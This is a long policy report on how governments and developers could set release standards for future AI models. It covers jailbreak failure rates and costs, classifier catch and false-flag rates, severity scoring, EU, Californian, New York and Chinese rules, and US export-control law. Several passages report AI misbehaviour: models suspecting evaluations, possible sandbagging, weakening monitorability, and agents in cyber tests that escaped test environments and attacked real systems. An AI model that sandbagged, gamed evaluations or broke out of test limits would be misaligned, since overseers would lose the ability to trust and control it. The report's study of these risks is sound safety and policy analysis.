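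Even a low failure rate can be a poor defence against someone who keeps trying. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For requests about chemical weapons, this was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, one of the better results. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. In practice the chance could be lower, because the developer may notice and close the account, or higher, because the attacker may learn from each refusal.

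The cost of a jailbreak may be a better measure than a failure rate because it takes into account that attackers persist. FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing. A release condition could set a minimum cost, though the estimate would still reflect the skill of one group of testers in one month.

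FAR.AI also published a minimum standard consisting of defences that some developers already use. Such a requirement is easy to apply to an unbuilt model because a developer can install the defences before knowing what the model can do. However, the defences may be unsuited to a new type of attack.

### A safeguard condition needs two numbers

In an invented example, 100 out of a million requests to a model are harmful. A classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

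If 100 of every million requests are harmful, a classifier that is 99% accurate on both harmful and harmless requests blocks 99 of the harmful ones. It also blocks 1% of the 999,900 harmless requests, or about 10,000. Only about one in every hundred blocked requests is harmful, because harmful requests are so rare. If the developer cuts the share of harmless requests it blocks to 0.1%, the classifier still blocks about ten harmless requests for each harmful one.

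A release condition that mentions only the catch rate is too easy to meet, because a classifier that blocks everything catches 100%. The condition should also limit false flags, for example by requiring a catch rate of at least 99% and a false-flag rate of at most 0.1%. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines the two, scoring models on how well they refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. A combined score is useful for customers comparing products, but officials would do better to keep the numbers separate, since a weak safeguard can still score well if it raises very few false flags.

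The catch rate is hard to confirm from live traffic because only 100 requests in the million are harmful and nobody has labelled them. Testers therefore have to write their own harmful requests. By the calculation above, they need about 300, all of them caught, to support a catch rate of 99%.

The percentages don't show whether a missed request was a homework question about malware or a plan to shut down a power station.

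### Scoring how bad a jailbreak is

The scale that Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners is an attempt to separate serious jailbreaks from trivial ones. Anthropic described four criteria in June:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The jailbreak significantly speeds up even experts |
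| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | The same technique works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already widely known online |

Capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker gets, and the other two describe how soon the jailbreak could cause real-world trouble. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic and the officials mainly disagreed about gain and breadth. A shared scale would have shown them which tests to run, though it would not have settled the disagreement.

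Severity scores, like baselines, should be dated, because two of them, capability gain and discoverability, can change while the model stays the same. A jailbreak that unlocked exploit-building in April 2026 would have scored high on capability gain. The same jailbreak might have scored lower in October, when people could download GLM-5.3 and get similar help without it. The discoverability score goes up as soon as someone publishes the technique.

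The June outline also doesn't explain how to combine the scores. Suppose two jailbreaks are scored from 1 to 5 on each criterion, in the table's order. One is well known and easy but adds little, and scores 1, 3, 5 and 5. The other is obscure and powerful, and scores 5, 4, 2 and 2. Adding the scores ranks the easy one as more severe, by 14 to 13, while multiplying them ranks the powerful one higher, by 80 to 75. If governments will act on the combined score, choosing the formula is a policy decision.

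Anthropic published an early draft after Fable 5 returned. The next public step came in November, when the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system for jailbreaks modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported that the proposed system covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match Anthropic's, and all four of the named companies belong to the Forum, so this is presumably the same project, now run by the Forum. The scale was still a proposal five months after the dispute that prompted it.

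It also matters who does the scoring. Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, tests models for many developers before release and knows people at others. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he writes that the developers still contest how severe his organisation's findings are, choose their own timetable for fixes and don't guarantee to act. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had given researchers any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Anthropic has promised to start fixing the most severe class immediately "upon confirmation of severity", but Anthropic itself confirms the severity.

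### Models that suspect a test

All of these calculations assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use, an assumption that is getting harder to defend. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that when the British institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave exactly as it would have otherwise. But testers can no longer take its good behaviour at face value. If a model behaves well in 300 trials and suspects a test in nearly all of them, the 1% bound applies to situations that look like tests, and may not apply to ordinary use by a customer.

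The problem affects tests of ability as well, because a model could deliberately do badly, which is called sandbagging. A model that sandbagged in the hospital study could score 12 instead of 31 and go on general sale without safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, discusses sandbagging as a possible route to catastrophic harm and lists among its limitations that models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes. It also warns that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". Such a change would make it harder to write a test for the next model in advance.

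One possible remedy is to have a second AI system monitor a model's actions and written reasoning for signs that the model is holding back or misbehaving. During the British institute's pre-deployment testing, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make such monitoring possible. They reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than expected. A standard that relies on reading a successor's reasoning should therefore include a check that the reasoning is still readable.

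Testers can also make their tests more realistic, but this creates risks. The British institute gave agents internet access in a cyber evaluation so they would have the same tools as an attacker. In a small number of runs, the agents used it against real systems. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and introduced tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring. It could not resume most of its testing until around the start of October. A pause like that would use up an entire 30-day review.

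### When outside reviewers check the threshold

Anthropic concluded in its August risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed that conclusion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR thought the conclusion was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

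This result is discouraging for a standard about future models, because limited ability is the one reassurance that probably won't apply to a successor. If the safeguards and alignment evidence aren't strong enough without it, a finding that one model is low-risk gives little reason to think the next one will be.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote, though it redacted nothing. A month of access to the models might have changed their view in either direction.

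In November METR reviewed a different section, on the risk that AI will automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which Anthropic had updated since its previous risk report. If an outside reviewer with extensive access can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, the threshold needs clearer wording or a better test. Two people can at least check a count of break-ins at a mock hospital and agree on it.

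### Secret tests and open ones

Ho and colleagues note that most benchmarks stop being useful within years or even months, because the best models get nearly everything right and their scores bunch together at the top. On the British institute's 32-step network attack, the best average rose from 22 steps in April 2026 to 28.5 in July, which leaves little room to measure later models.

*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on how Anthropic measured Mythos Preview, records that most of the benchmarks were already too easy for the model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found the same problem in testing the skills that matter for AI research. Anyone who agrees on a standard for future models therefore also has to agree to keep writing harder tasks.

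Publishing a test makes it become unreliable sooner, because the answers can end up in training data. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason, and the NSA's classified benchmark has the same advantage. Secrecy slows this process but doesn't stop it, because a developer that gets a score after every attempt can keep adjusting its model to raise the score without seeing the questions.

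Outsiders can't find mistakes in a secret test. It may contain wrong answers, or tasks that have little to do with the harm, and a developer that fails it has no way to show this. Outsiders can also draw the wrong conclusion from the part they see. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of its public risk report, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

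METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one.

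It seems best to keep current test questions secret and publish nearly everything else, including the harm being tested for, the scoring method, the number of attempts and the margin of error. Testers could also release old questions as they replace them. Outsiders could then check the quality of the old questions, and testers could compare a model's scores on old and new questions of equal difficulty. A much higher score on the old ones would suggest that the model had learned the answers in training. But this requires a steady supply of new questions, which would be hard to pay for on CAISI's small budget.

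## How do other governments and US states set standards with developers?

The European Union wrote its standard for advanced models, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, largely in public and published it on July 10, 2025. The code describes how developers should test their strongest models and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A small developer anywhere can download it and work out what its next model would have to go through, which it can't do with the White House's unpublished framework.

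The Code exists because of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Under the Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act states these duties in a few lines and leaves the methods to the Code.

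Companies must comply with the Act, but signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign can show compliance by following the Code, which involves less paperwork and gives them more legal certainty than other methods. Companies that don't sign must show compliance another way. The June order in the United States offers developers no comparable benefit for taking part.

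### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, called for participants on July 30, 2024. Eligible applicants formed a plenary with four working groups. According to the Commission, the AI Office chose independent experts to chair the groups, and participants could comment in meetings or in writing within two weeks. The chairs, who wrote the drafts, were therefore neither officials nor employees of the developers.

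The chairs published two drafts in late 2024 and a third in March 2025. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gave participants until March 30 to comment. The final text came out about ten weeks after the Act's deadline. In *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the Commission credited it to 13 independent experts, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including developers, academics, safety experts and civil society groups.

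Outsiders can compare the published drafts of the EU's general-purpose AI code of practice to see what changed, but the number of participants doesn't show whose comments led to the changes. Industry groups called the code too restrictive, and safety advocates called its drafters too deferential to companies, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

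The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, complaining that the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI aren't on the list either, although the last two released some of the strongest open-weight models of 2026. All of these companies still have to obey the Act if they offer their models in the EU.

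### A tier that no current model has reached

The Code's safety chapter applies only to the few developers whose models pose systemic risk. Each developer writes its own framework, as under the Seoul commitments, but the chapter specifies the contents in much more detail. The framework must cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, hacking, and harmful manipulation. For each danger, the developer sets a series of capability thresholds, called "systemic risk tiers", and describes the safeguards it would need at each tier.

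The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the developer's model has reached. Suppose the developer in the invented hospital example has a tier at 5 break-ins per 100 novices, and its current model enables 7. It must add a higher tier, say at 20, before it has a model that can reach that tier. The developer must also explain whether input from governments affects its decisions to develop or release models, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. Neither the June order nor the September accord asks companies for such an estimate.

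Under the EU's Code of Practice, the developer still picks the numbers for its tiers. It has to justify them and leave a safety margin, and the AI Office can object to a tier set at 60, but the Code doesn't specify a maximum number of break-ins.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the compute threshold, which can happen before training ends. It then has four weeks to confirm its framework, and must do so at least two weeks before release. The developer must send the AI Office the model's full safety report by the day of release, or within 15 business days afterwards if it has acted in good faith and sent an interim report. European officials may therefore first see the test results on launch day, whereas American officials can try the model itself before launch if the developer volunteers under the June order.

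Developers must reassess their frameworks at least once a year and generally update the reports on their most capable models every six months. They can skip some of the work for a new model if it is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model can't score meaningfully higher on relevant benchmarks, so a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model could qualify, but a stronger successor wouldn't.

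Signatories send most of the resulting documents to the AI Office. They publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the public may see little of this material, although the rules themselves are available in full.

### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

The EU AI Act's duties for developers applied from August 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate developers, order corrections or impose fines until August 2, 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). It can now also access models to evaluate them. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

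On July 20 the European Commission adopted procedural rules for its evaluations, including rules on access through APIs, the interfaces that let other software use a model (Sorainen, *European Legal Update*, 2026). A panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office, and people who work with developers can report violations confidentially (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

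*The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release and restrict their access to the market. Developers don't need the Commission's permission to launch, so officials have to find a problem and then act on it. On September 11, after the summer's incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would resemble the June shutdown of Fable 5, except that developers could have read about the Commission's power in advance.

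So far the AI Office has mostly requested information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models. Mätzler described the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The requests went to more than 30 recipients, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) on the Spanish site TIC's en la Web. Some concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and others concerned copyright and transparency.

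In October, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had asked companies about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the questions to the incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, says the Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient.

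*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) noted that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents had escaped from test environments. If that exemption applies, the AI Office has little power over a successor model in the months when its developer is finding out what it can do. No fine or recall seems to have followed by early December.

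### California holds developers to their own rules

In California, each large developer writes its own standard instead of following a shared code, and the state can penalise it for breaking that standard. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on September 29, 2025. The Act's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer of such models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework on ten topics, including its capability thresholds, the safeguards that follow from them, its use of outside evaluators and the risks of using its models internally. By the day it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and their results.

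California doesn't define what a good threshold is. An analysis for the State Assembly notes that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

Suppose a company's framework promises a classifier for any model that enables at least 20 break-ins per 100 novices. If the next model enables 31 and the company releases it without the classifier, the company has broken the law, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But the company could instead raise the threshold to 60 before the release and publish the change and a justification within 30 days, which would be embarrassing but apparently legal. The penalty is also small for companies of this size. The European maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million.

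The hospital example might not count as a catastrophic risk under California's law, which requires a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. For a cyberattack, the model must also act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and a novice who directs the model step by step is arguably providing meaningful oversight.

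SB 53 is stricter about the baseline for comparison. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that people can already find elsewhere, but only if the source is "other than a foundation model". So a developer can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a competitor's model would give the same one, which is roughly how Anthropic defended Fable 5.

The larger gap is in which models SB 53 covers. By Kaplan's count, most of the 2026 Claude models fall below the law's threshold for training compute. If that count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as the law's does, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to publish a transparency report for most of them. The EU's threshold is lower and much more likely to cover these models.

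California's Department of Technology must review the definition of a frontier model every year, starting by January 1, 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the definition is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. The first two criteria favour defining frontier models by compute rather than by a capability score. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass.

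### New York's faster reports

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stronger when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December but objected that it imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, copies much of SB 53 and drops the ban. Hochul was right that the bill lacked specificity, since developers couldn't tell what counted as an "unreasonable risk", but the amendment could have made the ban precise instead of removing it.

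The law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the remaining differences between New York's law and California's. New York requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can issue regulations, including further reporting and publication requirements, so New York can tighten some rules without a new law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

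Both states define a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls counts only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face hack caused no reported injuries, so it may well not have required a report.

Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The paper argues that mandatory transparency is the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says that bills in Michigan and Massachusetts share the same priorities.

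### Carnegie's study of the first year

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, November 2026) is a long study of how to put SB 53 into practice, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. According to the study, governments that regulate AI too early may lock in bad rules, and those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose their reasons, while public bodies check the claims. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor had commissioned.

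Verification is the weaker part of California's SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The statute's text largely supports this objection. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use, but the law doesn't let the office test a model or inspect a company's records.

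Singer and colleagues are more hopeful and call California's law "a critical first step," but they accept that the state still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They think early decisions about which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports will shape California's approach for years.

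The study is mainly a guide to implementation, and it doesn't show that SB 53 has made any model safer. Its contributors are close to the subject: one now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another works at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

### China registers services before launch

China comes closest to requiring a licence. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 15, 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for public services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

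China's main test comes from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024) has each provider build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. The provider or an outside assessor draws 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. A national standard with a similar approach took effect in November 2025.

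These tests can be written before a model exists, and they apply to every later model. But they mostly concern content, such as political subversion, discrimination and violations of other people's rights. A model could pass them and still be very good at breaking into hospital networks. The registration system covers services offered to the public in mainland China, so it isn't designed to decide whether Moonshot AI may let people abroad download Kimi K3.

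Companies help write the standards. Large developers such as Alibaba and Huawei belong to TC260's working groups, and the committee released a draft of the 2024 requirements for public comment. The Interim Measures became milder after consultation. The April 2023 draft required generated content to be true and accurate, while the final version requires providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy.

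Chinese regulators still have discretion over which models pass, even though the pass marks are published. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that regulators were testing models from ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies. An employee of one developer told the newspaper that the company had failed the first time for unclear reasons, and that the whole process took months.

### The Dumfries House Principles

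Britain's government tests models through the AI Security Institute, but the country's newest agreement with developers began with King Charles. In September 2026 he invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a charity that hosts policy discussions, then ran confidential talks. The talks produced ten principles, published on December 4. They call for AI to serve people and the environment, and for humans to remain responsible for the most consequential decisions, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

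The Dumfries House Principles on AI contain no test or threshold, so a developer can't use an aim like "prudence at the frontier", though reasonable, to decide whether a model's test results justify releasing it. The Ditchley Foundation says in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) that the principles aren't meant to prescribe a regulatory system. It calls the companies participants, whereas LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cites a BBC report that names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. LaCasse also found it unclear whether the principles bind anyone.

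### How the arrangements compare

| | EU Code | California and New York | China | Dumfries House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | Independent experts, with comments from companies and others | Each large developer, on topics fixed by law | A standards committee that includes companies | Ditchley and the participants, in private |
| What is public | The Code, and some summaries of frameworks and results | Frameworks and summaries of results, with redactions | The rules, the pass marks and a list of registered services | The principles |
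| What binds | The AI Act, which companies can meet by following the Code | The developer's own framework, plus reporting duties | The assessment and filing duties | Apparently nothing |
| Who can block a release | The Commission can restrict or recall a model, but launches need no approval | No state official under these laws | The regulator, by withholding registration | Nobody |
| How it changes | The AI Office reviews the Code, and developers review their frameworks yearly | Developers revise their frameworks, and legislatures change the scope | Regulators and the committee issue new rules and standards | No stated procedure |

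Each jurisdiction would treat the hypothetical successor that helps 31 in 100 novices break into a hospital network differently. In the EU, the developer would have to add safeguards until the risk was acceptable under the developer's own criteria, and the Commission could later demand more. In California or New York, the public could read a summary of the risk assessment if the developer treated the danger as catastrophic, but the state could penalise the developer only for breaking its own framework or its reporting duties. In China, the published test might not detect the problem.

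The EU's arrangement seems the best suited to future models, because it makes developers plan for a level of ability their models haven't reached and gives officials a way to intervene. It is also easier to update. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold itself, unless the European Parliament or the member states object, while California needs a new law to change its own.

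## Is government control over releases lawful and predictable?

The European Commission's power to recall a model comes from a law about AI, but the Commerce Department used an export law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026. That law governs goods and technology that go to foreign countries or foreign people. No court appears to have decided whether it covers people who only type questions into a model.

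### A letter to one company

Lutnick's letter of June 12 was an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that it now needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. According to Heal Security, the letter cited both a regulation about foreign military intelligence and the Act's section on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security.

That regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, clearly allows private letters. Officials may tell a company "individually by specific notice" that it needs a licence because of an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence services will get the item.

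The scope of the June letter is harder to defend. The regulation is about Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and a few other countries, such as Iran and North Korea, but Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this odd and notes that the letter didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The government could reply that the regulation also covers "diversion", and that someone in Toronto can easily pass an account to an officer in Moscow. That is a fair point, but it would justify a worldwide licence requirement for almost any online product.

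Under the same regulation, officials review licence applications with a "presumption of denial", so they would probably have rejected an application from Anthropic. The company negotiated instead, and Lutnick lifted the requirement by the end of the month.

Kessler told the House committee in July that "is informed" letters need no interagency review, unlike licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review, S&P Global reported. He seems to be right about the regulation, which mentions no other agency. But the Act ties interim controls to technologies that several agencies have identified together, in a process that includes public comment. Published accounts of the letter don't mention that process.

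### Does using a model count as exporting it?

Suppose a German engineer working in Texas asks Fable 5 to check some code. A server sends back an answer, but the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on the server. Under the export rules, this exchange is a "deemed export" only if Anthropic has released "technology" or source code to her.

A Harvard Law Review essay argues that letting foreign users run a model remotely probably doesn't count as releasing its technology under US export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and it said in 2016 that "potential access" to a technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. The rules on deemed exports also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a patient engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code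 from it.

The government's best reply is that developers can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of doing this to its models. If answers can transfer a model's abilities, selling them looks more like releasing the technology. But source code can also be reconstructed from object code, though, as with distillation, the process is slow and imperfect, and the rules don't treat that possibility as a release.

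In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless gives a broader version of the government's case, in which export controls have always covered intangible technology and a frontier model is just the kind of capability they exist to govern. This is a good argument for writing a rule about access to models, but a weaker one for the claim that the existing rules already contain one.

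Law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised another possibility, that a single answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. That theory might cover an answer about missile parts, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and didn't identify any such answers.

In May 2025, BIS also rescinded a Biden-era rule that might have helped by putting some model weights on the export control list. Even that rule might not have settled the status of users who never receive the weights.

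### Can a court review the letter?

Congress made these decisions unusually hard to challenge. The U.S. Code exempts functions under the export control law, with narrow exceptions, from the main provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act. Those provisions normally require agencies to publish a proposed rule and take comments, and they let anyone harmed by a decision ask a court to set it aside as "arbitrary and capricious". The 1979 export law had a similar exemption from court review, according to the National Academies.

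A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution, because courts are very reluctant to read a statute as barring such claims. It can also argue that officials went completely beyond their legal powers, but that claim is hard to win.

One of Anthropic's customers, the litigation technology startup Legion LegalTech, did sue in Washington on June 23. It had built its platform on Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, so the government can argue that the court has nothing left to decide. Legion has a decent answer, because a defendant who stops doing something usually has to show that it clearly won't happen again, and Lutnick expressly reserved the right in his letter to bring the controls back.

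### When does a voluntary arrangement stop being voluntary?

The best test of whether a government review is voluntary is what a developer would lose by declining it. The review is voluntary if the developer would lose only the government's advice, but if it may lose the right to sell its model, the review is formally voluntary but not in practice. Most of the American arrangements fall between these two cases.

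The June 2 order has no penalty for staying out of its framework, but federal purchasing is one source of pressure to join. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners. Ropes & Gray adds that voluntary frameworks tend to "harden into de facto standards of care" once most of an industry has joined. A developer that skipped a review might then have to explain why if something went wrong.

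Renewed export controls would be a much larger threat. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary framework. Kessler answered by reminding him that BIS had "tools at our disposal." Kessler ran the office that had just used those tools, so a developer could reasonably take this as a warning.

### The Pentagon's supply chain designation

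The government had already shown in February how damaging a refusal could be. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is essential. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with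 the company.

The formal paperwork followed in early March under two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond, and misused a law aimed at sabotage by adversaries. The Pentagon gave its whole rationale in a four-page memo. Its main concern was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government didn't dispute this. The government instead cited the risk that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.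 Lin also noted that a day after the designation, the memo's author had emailed Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal.

On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government on the other designation, which restricts the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. The majority held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude in its systems created a national security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic said it was considering further review, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

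The rulings concern different statutes, so both can stand for now. Together they suggest that the Pentagon can refuse to rely on a supplier it distrusts, but that the government can't use that distrust to punish the supplier everywhere else. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, thinks Lin gave the Pentagon too little discretion. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he argues that she underestimated the uncertainty created when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Technology companies worry more about the appeals court's ruling. Their trade association, CCIA, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain.

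The dispute was about how the military may use a model, not when a developer may release one. It still matters for release standards because a developer negotiating over its next model has seen what happened to Anthropic, which estimated that the full set of measures would have reduced its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

### Does the United States have a de facto licensing system?

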